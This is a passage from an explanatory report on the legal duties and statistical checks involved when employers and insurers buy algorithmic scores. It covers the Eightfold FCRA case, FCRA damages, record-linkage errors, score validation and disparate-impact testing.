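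Eightfold disputes the premise about data, saying that its data come from candidates and customers. In July 2026 it also told the court that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). If that is right, the plaintiffs lose their strongest argument, that Eightfold uses outside data. But Eightfold's account is hard to reconcile with its marketing, unless the outside data only train the model and never enter an individual applicant's profile. Even then, the data from customers could include other employers' applicants, making Eightfold's product resemble the tool trained on other retailers' applications.

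The company also denies that its match score is a consumer report. It argues that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In a document the plaintiffs quote, Eightfold describes the score as a match between a candidate and a particular job, not a stand-alone score for the candidate. But the FCRA's definition of a consumer report covers any information "bearing on" personal characteristics, and a prediction that someone will do badly in a job is information about that person as well as the job.

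Eightfold's remaining argument is that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it makes software that employers build into their own HR systems. The Fannie Mae decision helps Eightfold because the trial court has to follow it. But Fannie Mae's customers entered the borrower's information and ordered the credit reports themselves. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold adds information of its own and keeps applicants' data to evaluate other people, which, if proved, would mean that it does more than supply software.

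An earlier case against LinkedIn also favours vendors. LinkedIn let recruiters search for people who had worked at the same company as an applicant at the same time, and so might serve as references. The law firm Mintz (2015) explained that LinkedIn did not tell the applicant about the search. Several applicants claimed that the results were consumer reports. The judge dismissed the claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, 2015), partly because LinkedIn's members had posted their own work histories in order to share them. Eightfold can make a similar point about applicants who submit their own CVs. But Eightfold gives employers a judgement about the applicant, while LinkedIn's search only listed possible references.

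If the facts are as the plaintiffs allege, they have the better argument, because gathering outside information about applicants and selling an evaluation of it is nearly what a background-check company does. If Eightfold's version is right, the case is much closer and would depend on whether the vendor or the employer "evaluates" a CV when the employer runs it through the vendor's model.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case around the start of September, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as open on 1 October. As in the driving-data cases, a ruling for the plaintiffs at this stage would not establish that their allegations are true.

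### Should legislators decide instead?

In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, Jon Polenberg (2026), a business trial lawyer in Florida, argues that courts should leave the matter to legislators. He says consumer reporting laws regulate companies that choose to compile reports on people and sell them, whereas AI software produces a result only when somebody activates it, for example by submitting a CV. The developer neither chooses whom to evaluate nor controls what the employer does with the result. In his view, treating the developer as a reporting agency would make every maker of an AI tool responsible for whatever its users produce.

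Polenberg suggests that courts ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who controlled what data went in, when the system ran and how long the results were kept. These are sensible questions, but they do not clearly favour Eightfold. If the plaintiffs are right that Eightfold gathers profiles from outside sources and retains applicants' data for its own purposes, it controls much of the process. The FCRA covers background-check companies even though they, too, wait for an employer to order a report.

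The plaintiffs rely on the Act's history to show that Congress had computers in mind. In 1969 Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described a company whose files on 45 million people included details of their drinking and adultery. During the debates, members of Congress also worried that computerised data banks could make someone unemployable without cause. This history weakens the argument that the Act was written only for paper files, though it does not prove that Congress meant to cover match scores, which did not yet exist.

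The judge has to decide whether the existing words of the Act cover what Eightfold is alleged to have done. Legislators could write clearer rules, and a law written for AI hiring could fit it better than one from 1970, but she cannot postpone the case until they do.

### What the vendor and the employer must do if the answer is yes

If a hiring score is a consumer report, the FCRA gives the vendor and the employer separate duties.

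| Stage | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vendor supplies the score | Checks who the employer is and why it wants the report, obtains its certification, explains its duties and supplies a summary of applicants' rights | Tells the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, gets her permission, and certifies that it has done so, will follow the steps below and will not use the report to discriminate unlawfully |
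| While preparing the score | Follows reasonable procedures for accuracy and leaves out most negative items more than seven years old, other than convictions | No specific duty |
| Before a rejection based on the score | No specific duty | Gives the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of her rights, and allows time for a reply |
| After the rejection | No specific duty | Sends an adverse-action notice |
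| When the applicant asks to see or correct the data | Shows her the file and its sources, investigates what she disputes and corrects errors | No specific duty |

If Tarnbrook's software rejects everyone below 3 as soon as the scores arrive, it turns people down before they have seen a report. To meet these duties, Tarnbrook would have to hold those applications, send each applicant a copy of the report, and wait for what Fisher Phillips calls "a reasonable period of time". With 9,000 low scores among 10,000 applicants, it would have to send 9,000 copies and then up to 9,000 notices, and it cannot send the copies unless the vendor's contract allows it.

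The employer's copy also matters because the Act lets a consumer reporting agency leave risk scores and other predictors out of the files it must show people. An applicant who asks the vendor for her file might see her work history but not the score of 2.5 computed from it.

Corrie has fewer duties. It does not need the customer's permission for underwriting, as the Illinois judge held in the Allstate case, and does not have to send the customer a copy of the report before it acts. It must still have a permitted purpose for getting the report, and must notify the customer if it refuses cover or charges more because of the score.

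California also has its own Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, passed in 1975, which covers information on character, general reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living. The plaintiffs in *Kistler* also sue under this Act. An employer must tell the applicant what kind of investigation it is ordering and why, name the agency and give its contact details, get her written consent and let her obtain a copy. Tarnbrook therefore cannot satisfy California law with a form that mentions "third-party assessment tools" but doesn't name the vendor.

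### What a violation could cost

For a wilful violation of the FCRA, a person can recover either her actual losses or statutory damages of $100 to $1,000, which require no proof of the amount lost. Suppose Tarnbrook scored all 10,000 applicants without a disclosure or permission, the score was a consumer report, and a court found the violation wilful. At one award per applicant, statutory damages would total between $1 million and $10 million. The court could add punitive damages, with no statutory maximum, and Tarnbrook would have to pay the applicants' legal fees.

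This figure counts everyone who was scored, including those who were hired. If the violation is failing to send copies before rejection, only rejected applicants count, so 9,000 rejections would make the range $900,000 to $9 million. Later rounds of hiring add to the exposure. People generally must sue within two years of discovering a violation and within five years of when it happened, and applicants who don't know that a score exists may discover the violation late.

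For a negligent violation, applicants can recover only their actual losses and legal fees under the Act. If 20 applicants could each prove a loss of $3,000, Tarnbrook would owe them $60,000 for those losses. Most applicants could not prove any loss, because they would have to show that the violation cost them the job or harmed them in some other way. If the violation was wilful, Tarnbrook could instead owe several million dollars.

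A company violates the Act wilfully if it does so knowingly or recklessly. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a company that follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of the Act is not reckless. This is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs in *Kistler*. They argue that the certification rule is plain and that Eightfold had lawyers who could understand it, but the rule applies only to consumer reports, and whether a match score is one remains disputed. They also cite the CFPB's circular as a warning to Eightfold, although the bureau had withdrawn it before July 2025, the earliest application date given in the complaint.

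Tarnbrook could make the same defence today if its tool scored only submitted CVs. The defence would be harder to make if Tarnbrook knew the vendor was adding purchased employment histories, because companies that sell such information for hiring have long had to follow the FCRA. A ruling against Eightfold would also weaken the defence for employers that carried on as before, especially if an appeals court upheld it. Epstein Becker Green warn that employers using Eightfold could be drawn into the litigation.

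California's law allows larger awards, even if the violation was not wilful. Someone who sues individually can recover the greater of her actual losses or $10,000 from a vendor or an employer that breaks the law. The $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions, so 2,000 Californian applicants could not use it to claim $20 million from Tarnbrook in a single class action. If 50 of them sued separately and won, Tarnbrook would owe at least $500,000.

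Where applicants sue can also matter. Federal courts require a concrete injury, and an applicant who received no disclosure but got the job might not have one. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, August 2026) reported that one California appeal court had allowed FCRA claims in state court without such an injury, while another had disagreed. Until the state's Supreme Court resolves the split, Tarnbrook cannot assume that applicants it hired have no claim.

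## Checking the records and whether the score predicts anything

A vendor can follow every FCRA procedure and still sell a score that is based on someone else's records, or that predicts nothing useful even when the records are right. A licensee should check the records first, because a study of 100,000 drivers can show that a score works on average even if thousands of them have errors in their files.

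### How record linkage weighs the evidence

Most record linkage builds on a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, such as name or birth date, the software needs the probability that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person (*m*) and the probability that it agrees by chance when they belong to different people (*u*). *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) gives the weight of evidence from a comparison as the logarithm of *m*/*u*. If the fields are independent, the software can add up their weights.

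The invented figures below use logarithms to base 10, so each extra point means ten times stronger evidence that two records describe one person.

| Field | Agrees if same person | Agrees if different people | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name (Maria Lopez) | 90% | 0.09% | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| Birth date | 96% | 0.006% | +4.2 | −1.4 |
| Address | 60% | 0.006% | +4.0 | −0.4 |

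A different address lowers the score only slightly because people move. The two neighbours named Maria Lopez in the earlier example have the same name and address but different birth dates, so their records score 3.0 + 4.0 − 1.4 = 5.6. The Maria Lopez who moved house has the same name and birth date as in her old record but a different address, so her records score 3.0 + 4.2 − 0.4 = 6.8. A threshold of 6 handles both cases correctly. A threshold of 5 would falsely match the neighbours, and a threshold of 7 would miss the match for the woman who moved.

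Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. The software links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. With thresholds of 5 and 7, both Maria Lopez cases would go to a reviewer. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that, for any chosen error rates, this rule sends as few pairs as possible to review. But people still choose the thresholds by judgement, and review costs money. Corrie Mutual should therefore ask its vendor what the thresholds are and whether anyone reviews the pairs between them.

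The weight for a name should also depend on how common the name is. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) notes, for example, that two records sharing the name "Xander" are more likely to match than two sharing "John". If only one person in a million had Maria's name, agreement on it would be worth about 6 points instead of 3. Software that gives every name the same weight will make more false matches among people with common names.

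Adding the weights can also overstate the evidence. If a father and son are both called Daniel Ortiz and live together, their records agree on name and address, and they score 7.0 if one record lacks a birth date. The software counts the shared address as separate evidence, although relatives often share both a surname and a home. According to *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes* (2020), the statisticians Thomas Belin and Donald Rubin noticed in 1995 that fields usually aren't independent, so error rates calculated by assuming independence don't match the real ones.

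### Why a small error rate can produce many false flags

Suppose Tarnbrook Stores' vendor searches criminal records for all 10,000 applicants, 5% of whom have a conviction. The linkage finds 95% of those convictions and wrongly attaches a conviction to 1% of the other applicants.

| | Has a conviction | Has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 95 | 570 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 9,405 | 9,430 |
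| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 570 people flagged, 95 have no conviction, so about 17% of the flags are wrong. The vendor could still advertise 98.8% accuracy, because it classified 9,880 of the 10,000 applicants correctly. It could also quote a false-positive rate of 1%, which is 95 divided by the 9,500 people without a conviction. Tarnbrook needs the 17% figure, the share of all links that are wrong, which *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) calls the false match rate.

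The share of flags that are wrong depends on how rare the record is. If only 100 of 10,000 applicants had a conviction, the same software would find 95 of them and wrongly flag 99 other people, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A vendor's figure from one group of applicants may therefore not hold for another. Tarnbrook can estimate its own figure by checking court records for 100 randomly chosen flagged applicants.

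### Error rates in brokered data

*Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest measurement. It compared property data from two large brokers, ATTOM and Cotality, with official records of the 153,044 single-family home sales in Cook County, Illinois, from 2018 to 2021. The study did not test insurance scores, but data on houses matter to home insurers. Each broker's data had no match for 12–15% of the sales, mostly because the broker lacked the sale or had mislabelled it, for example as a foreclosure. Among matched sales, the brokers' prices were off by more than 5% in 1–2% of cases, often by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

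Most of the wrong prices were simple fractions or multiples of the right one, and about half were exactly two-thirds of it. One broker told the researchers that when it lacks a price, it may calculate one from the tax paid on the sale. The county has 75 municipalities that set their own rates, so using the wrong town's rate, or mistaking the buyer's share of the tax for the seller's, would produce this kind of error. A broker that calculated prices from the tax would have been recording inferred prices as if they were observed.

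Two findings weaken checks that a licensee might otherwise rely on. The brokers' prices had distributions close to the county's, so summary statistics would not have revealed the errors. Checking against a second broker would not have helped much either, because about three-quarters of the sales that one broker had priced wrongly were also wrong at the other, and the two wrong prices were identical in 99.8% of those cases. These brokers had an unusual reason to share errors, since an FTC order had required Cotality to share data with ATTOM, but Smith and colleagues point out that brokers commonly buy data from one another anyway.

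Personal data can contain invented values too. In *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), researchers created test profiles and bought data about them from QuoteWizard, which sells the details of people looking for insurance. The record they bought had two wrong values, which also appeared in other people's records. They suspected that QuoteWizard had filled gaps with placeholders or with another broker's data. This single test record shows that such errors occur, but not how often.

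For hiring, the most detailed evidence is in Lageson and Stewart's *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024). They compared 101 people's official New Jersey records with a background check from an FCRA-regulated company and a report from an unregulated people-search service. For 60% of participants, the regulated check listed at least one charge that was not in the state's records, and for 90% it omitted at least one that was in them. The unregulated reports had similar rates, 50% and 92%.

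Counting charges instead of people gives a clearer comparison. Accurso reports in *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives* that the state listed 1,323 charges. The regulated checks missed 672 of them and included 472 that the state did not list, so about 42% of the charges they reported were absent from the official record. In the unregulated reports, 73.5% of the charges were absent from it.

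Robert Stewart, one of the researchers, told Maryland Today (*Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*) that companies link records by names, aliases and birth dates, whereas police use fingerprints. One participant lost a job because of another man's conviction. The two men had the same name, the same birthday and three of the same last four Social Security digits, so most matching software would have linked them.

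Tarnbrook cannot apply these percentages to its own applicants. Legal aid organisations had referred the participants, all of whom had been charged with an offence at least once, so the software had more real records to find, confuse or miss. The state's records could also contain errors. The study still establishes that a vendor's compliance with the FCRA is poor evidence that its records are accurate.

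### TransUnion v. Ramirez

The best-known lawsuit over a linkage error began when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit in Dublin, California, in 2011. The dealer refused because Ramirez's name was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021).

TransUnion, one of the largest US credit bureaus, sold an extra service that compared customers with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names, according to *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez*, even though thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with someone on the list. TransUnion called each result a "potential match", using only one row of the table of weights above.

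Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such alerts. A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully violated the FCRA and awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that only the 1,853 people whose alerts had gone to a business could sue over them in federal court. The Court found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, comparing a false alert that nobody outside the company sees to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. It also rejected TransUnion's argument that "potential match" was technically true, because being labelled a potential terrorist does much the same damage as being labelled a terrorist.

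The case did not settle whether sending a company a score based on a false record is itself a concrete harm. If Corrie's vendor puts another driver's accident in Maria Lopez's file and sends Corrie only a score of 40, the false record stays with the vendor but still affects the score Corrie receives. If Corrie charged Lopez $200 more because of the score, she lost money, which courts readily accept as a concrete harm. If Corrie received the score but did not use it, her claim would be much weaker.

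### The duty of accuracy and the right to dispute

The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* requires a consumer reporting agency to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when it prepares a report. The duty concerns procedures, so one false match does not prove a violation. Matching on names alone when birth dates are available, as TransUnion did, is hard to defend. A vendor that compares several fields, reviews doubtful pairs and measures its false match rate has a stronger defense, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

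Someone who finds an error can dispute it. Suppose a Tarnbrook applicant receives her report before being rejected and sees a conviction that isn't hers. She tells the vendor. Under *15 USC 1681i*, the vendor must investigate for free and normally has 30 days to confirm, correct or delete the entry. It must send her the result within five business days of finishing, with a report based on the revised file, and must describe how it checked the entry if she asks. If it deletes the entry, she can also have it notify employers who received a report on her in the past two years.

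This route may take too long, because Tarnbrook could fill the job within the 30 days. Tarnbrook can avoid this by keeping her application open. It should then order a new score, since the old one will still be in its system.

The procedure depends on the vendor being a consumer reporting agency. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that only 4% of the brokers on California's register told the state they were subject to the FCRA. Californians have separate rights under the state's privacy law, including rights to see and correct their data. The researchers examined how 250 of the 522 registered brokers handled requests. They estimated that 92% of brokers let people ask what data the broker holds, but 43% did not offer all six of the rights in the law. They give no separate figure for correction, and California does not require brokers to report how many correction requests they receive, though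 it does for most other kinds of request.

A working request form also doesn't guarantee an answer. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one California resident tried to get her data from every broker on the register. She could submit requests to 454 of them, and 43% of those never responded. Most that did respond had no data about her, but she had to give each one identifying details to find that out. A person who gets no answer can complain to the state's privacy agency but generally cannot sue. A licensee should therefore not assume that people have already found and corrected the mistakes in a broker's files.

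### Testing a hiring score against later performance

Once Tarnbrook is reasonably confident in the records, it can test whether the score predicts real outcomes, which is called validation. For hiring, the usual measure is the correlation between people's scores and their later performance. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

Suppose 1,000 of Tarnbrook's 10,000 applicants score 3 or more, and Tarnbrook hires 400 of those 1,000. A year later, their scores have a correlation of 0.20 with their managers' ratings. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 employees with above-average scores will also have above-average ratings, compared with 50 if scores and ratings were unrelated. This advantage is small but could be worth having over thousands of hires. The comparison is a fair test only if the managers haven't seen the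 scores, which might otherwise have influenced their ratings.

Tarnbrook has no ratings for the 9,600 people it didn't hire. Everyone it hired scored between 3 and 5, and this narrow range of good scores tends to make the correlation look weaker than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists have a standard correction for this. If *r* is the correlation among those hired, and *k* is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired, the corrected correlation is *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²). With *r* = 0.20 and *k* = 2, that is 0.38.

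The correction assumes that the same straight-line relationship continues below 3, where Tarnbrook has no data, but applicants with a 2 might do the job just as well as those with a 3. Too much correction can also make a test look more predictive than it is. In 2022, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined earlier research and concluded that many corrections had been too large. The estimated correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance fell from 0.51 to 0.31. A vendor that reports a corrected correlation should also report the uncorrected one.

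A better solution is to collect the missing outcomes. Tarnbrook could obtain scores for one season's applicants but hide the scores from recruiters, who would hire as they always had. Some people with low scores would get jobs, and after a year Tarnbrook could compare them with the higher-scoring hires. It would still need the applicants' permission if the score is a consumer report, and it would have to wait a year before using a product it had paid for.

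Vendors usually offer a study that pools many employers. Suppose Tarnbrook's vendor reports a correlation of 0.30 between score and retention across 8,000 hires at 20 companies. One is a call centre where the average score is 2 and half of new staff stay for a year. Another is a bank where the average is 4 and 80% stay. Even if the score doesn't predict who will stay at either company, the pooled data will make it appear to, because the bank has both higher scores and better retention. Tarnbrook should ask for the correlation within each company, particularly those that employ shop staff.

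Still, a small employer's own study can be worse than a pooled one. With 40 hires, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.12 to 0.48. With 400 hires, the range is about 0.10 to 0.29. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued from the 1970s onwards that much of the apparent variation between employers' results comes from this kind of chance. A shop that hires ten people a year mostly has to rely on evidence from similar employers, but Tarnbrook hires enough people to run its own test.

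### Testing an insurance score with a lift table

Insurers have an easier outcome to measure, the cost of claims, and they usually test a score with a lift table. Corrie scores its 100,000 policies using only data from before the policy year, sorts them by score, divides them into tenths and compares the average cost of claims in each tenth. The lift is the average cost in the tenth scored riskiest divided by the average cost in the tenth scored safest.

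| Policies, sorted by score | Average claims cost | After allowing for existing rating factors |
|---|---|---|
| Safest tenth | $360 | $540 |
| Fifth tenth | $550 | $610 |
| Riskiest tenth | $1,080 | $690 |
| All policies | $615 | $615 |
| Lift | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Much of the lift of 3.0 reflects risks Corrie already charges more for, since many drivers in the riskiest tenth are young, have had accidents or have city addresses. Corrie's existing prices predicted an average cost of about $963 for the riskiest tenth and $410 for the safest. Actual costs were about 12% higher than predicted for the riskiest tenth and 12% lower for the safest. Applying those differences to the overall average of $615 gives $690 and $540, so the lift from the score itself is only 1.3.

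The smaller figure is the relevant one for Corrie's decision to buy. It may still justify the purchase, because a competitor that uses the score when Corrie does not can offer Corrie's safest drivers lower prices and leave Corrie with the riskier ones. But a vendor that quotes only the 3.0 overstates what the score adds, because that figure includes what Corrie could already predict without it.

Corrie should also check that the vendor didn't build the model on the same policies, because a model can fit accidents that happened by chance and won't happen again. A gap of $150 is unlikely to be luck with 10,000 policies in each tenth, but it easily could be with 1,000, because a few large claims can change the average. Like Tarnbrook, Corrie lacks some outcomes, since it doesn't know about the later accidents of people it refused or of those who found its quote too high and went elsewhere.

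### Predicting the wrong outcome

A score can pass these tests and still predict something other than what the licensee wants to know. In the standard example, from *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), US health systems used a commercial score to choose patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the vendor had trained the score to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

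The score predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same costs, so a lift table based on costs would have shown no problem. But among patients at the score that automatically qualified people for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so a model that predicted spending rated them as healthier than they were. Working with the vendor, the researchers tried a score that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the difference in illness by 84%.

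The same mistake is easy to make in hiring. Past hiring decisions are plentiful and job performance is hard to measure, so a vendor may train its model to predict whom recruiters chose. Such a score could match recruiters' choices almost perfectly without predicting who would do the job well. In insurance, the number of claims can differ from the number of accidents because some drivers pay for small repairs themselves. Corrie might accept that, since it pays only for claims, but it could not then call the score a measure of safe driving.

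### Is correlation enough?

Many actuaries, the specialists who work out insurance prices, hold that a factor is justified if it improves the prediction of losses. The US Actuarial Standards Board took this position in its 2005 standard on classifying risks, which doesn't require actuaries to show that a factor causes losses. Requiring such proof would be impractical, because insurers can't randomly give people bad credit to test whether it makes them crash. If insurers could use only proven causes, they would lose many factors that predict losses, and safe drivers would pay more to cover the losses of risky ones.

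Critics reply that people should not pay more because of a factor nobody can explain. As a compromise, under the NAIC's guidance on reviewing predictive models, regulators look for a "rational explanation", a plausible account that an educated layperson could follow, without requiring proof of cause. Hard braking easily meets this standard, because drivers who follow too closely have to brake hard. A finding that owners of a certain phone model have more accidents would be harder to explain.

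An explanation of why an input predicts accidents offers some protection against coincidence. If a vendor tests 2,000 inputs that have nothing to do with accidents, about 100 will appear to be related to them at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. Testing on drivers who weren't in the original data will remove most of these, so an insurer that does this properly has less need of an explanation. But a relationship that holds this year can disappear when people's habits change, and someone who knows why it existed is more likely to notice. Plausible explanations are also easy to invent afterwards. If owners of old phones crashed more, one could say that they take fewer precautions, and if they crashed less, that they are less distracted.

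Critics also argue that people should be able to influence the price they pay. A driver can learn to brake more gently, and if doing so improves her score, there may be fewer accidents. But insurers already charge by age, which nobody can change, so critics who treat control as an absolute requirement would have to reject pricing by age too. The principle is also hard to apply to a score. Someone who drives at midnight to see friends could go earlier, but a hospital porter on the night shift could not, and a model that uses only the time of the trip will deduct the same number of points from both.

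## Testing a purchased score for discrimination

A score can draw on correct records and predict accurately, yet still lead employers to reject or insurers to overcharge one group much more often than another. Under US law, this is disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule has unequal results, whether or not anyone intended them. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Vendors rarely use race as an input, so a licensee usually tests for disparate impact.

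The licensee can test a purchased score for discrimination with only query access, meaning it can submit cases and see the scores, but not the model or its training data. It chooses which decision to test, finds out or estimates each person's group, and compares the groups' results separately for each job or product. If it finds a gap, it looks for an alternative with a smaller one.

### Choosing the decision

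The test should cover the decision the licensee makes. If Tarnbrook Stores interviews everyone who scores 3 or more, it should compare the share of each group that reaches 3, not the groups' average scores. If its recruiters read down a ranked list and stop after 500 names, the threshold is the score of the 500th person.

The same scores can pass a discrimination test at one cut-off and fail it at another. Suppose 60% of men and 51% of women score at least 3, while 20% of men and 12% of women score at least 4. The women's rate is 85% of the men's at the lower cut-off but only 60% at the higher one. If Tarnbrook requires a 4 for managers, a vendor's test at a cut-off of 3 would therefore be of little use to it.

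Corrie Mutual uses its driving score to set prices, so it has no pass rate to compare. It can test the score by pricing each policy twice, once with the driver's own score and once with the average score. If using drivers' own scores raises the average premium by $40 a year in one group and lowers it by $12 in another, the score accounts for a $52 gap between them. Corrie can run this test without the vendor's help because it already has the scores and its own pricing rules.

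### Finding out who belongs to which group

The simplest way to learn people's race or sex is to ask them on a voluntary form that recruiters and underwriters never see. But many people leave such forms blank, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

Lenders have faced this problem for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in testing US lenders' models for discrimination, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Lenders were reluctant to collect customers' race, but a CFPB paper gave many of them a way to test by indicating that they could estimate race from surnames and addresses.

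The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, multiplies two probabilities for each racial group: the share of people with the customer's surname who belong to the group, and the share of the group's members who live in the customer's neighbourhood. It then scales the products to add up to 100%. Suppose half the people with a customer's surname are Black and half are white, and her neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and four in 10,000 of its white residents. The products are in the ratio 1 to 4, so the method gives her a 20% chance of being Black and an 80% chance of being white.

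If Corrie labels a customer white when she has a four-in-five chance of being white and a one-in-five chance of being Black, it will be wrong for one in five customers like her. Such errors can make a racial gap look smaller than it is. Suppose an insurer offers its best price to 60% of white customers and 40% of Black customers, a ratio of 0.67. If 20% of the customers it labels Black are white, and 10% of those it labels white are Black, it will measure rates of 58% and 44%, a ratio of 0.76. Counting the customer as one-fifth Black and four-fifths white doesn't solve the problem, because her result then counts towards both groups' averages.

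Errors can also exaggerate a gap. The method tends to label white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods as Black, and Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. If the insurer charges more in mostly Black neighbourhoods, these mistakes raise the average premium for customers labelled Black and lower it for those labelled white. Corrie can find out which error matters more by asking a sample of customers for their race and comparing the gap based on their answers with the gap based on the estimates.

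### The impact ratio and the significance test

The usual measure of discrimination in hiring still comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

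If *s*₁ is the selection rate of the group in question and *s*₂ is the rate of the most selected group, then

impact ratio = *s*₁ / *s*₂

A ratio below 0.8 fails what people call the four-fifths rule. To judge whether the gap could be luck, the licensee also computes

*z* = (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and *p* is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the groups really had the same chance, a gap large enough to put *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

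The two measures can disagree. If a shop selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.70 but *z* is only about 1.0, so the shop has too few applicants to tell whether the gap is due to chance. If a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women, *z* is 2.8 but the ratio is 0.96, so the gap is probably real but small. The ratio is also a poor guide when almost everyone passes. If an insurer accepts 99% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.97, but the insurer refuses the second group four times as often.

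### Why each job needs its own test

Suppose Tarnbrook uses the same vendor's score for two jobs.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | Above 1 |

In job A the combined selection rate is 640 of 900, or 71%, and *z* is about 6.6, so the gap between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. But in the pooled figures group Y does slightly better than group X, because 80% of group Y's applications were for job A, which is easier to get, compared with half of group X's. The pooled figures mix the effect of the score with the effect of where people applied.

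If Tarnbrook has many jobs with only a few applicants each, it can compare the groups within each job and then add up the differences. If the 640 people selected for job A had come from both groups in proportion to their applications, about 284 would have been from group Y. Only 240 were, a shortfall of 44. Job B has no shortfall, so the total is 44 and the gap remains visible.

Pooling had a similar effect in real data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The hiring vendor pymetrics scored all of the applications.

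Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 current employees in the role apart from random people in its database by how they played. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. The researchers treated everyone else as rejected, because positions attracted 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to read them all.

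| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate across all positions (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to white applicants' rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions that failed both tests | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

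With all positions pooled, Black and Asian applicants both pass the four-fifths rule comfortably, as pymetrics' own researchers had found earlier. When each position was tested separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data (10.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance, so the analysis used a correction that aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the positions flagged. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have been flagged. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in the positions that failed, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

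These gaps appeared even though the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. A vendor's assurance that it has "debiased" a model is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the licensee's own applicants, and so is an audit that pools data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's guidance on its required bias audits appears to let vendors pool data this way.

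The study also tested combinations of race and sex. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions that failed the tests for Black women, well above the figure for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the tests compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and the highest of eight or more rates tends to be higher than the highest of four.

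### Rejection by every employer

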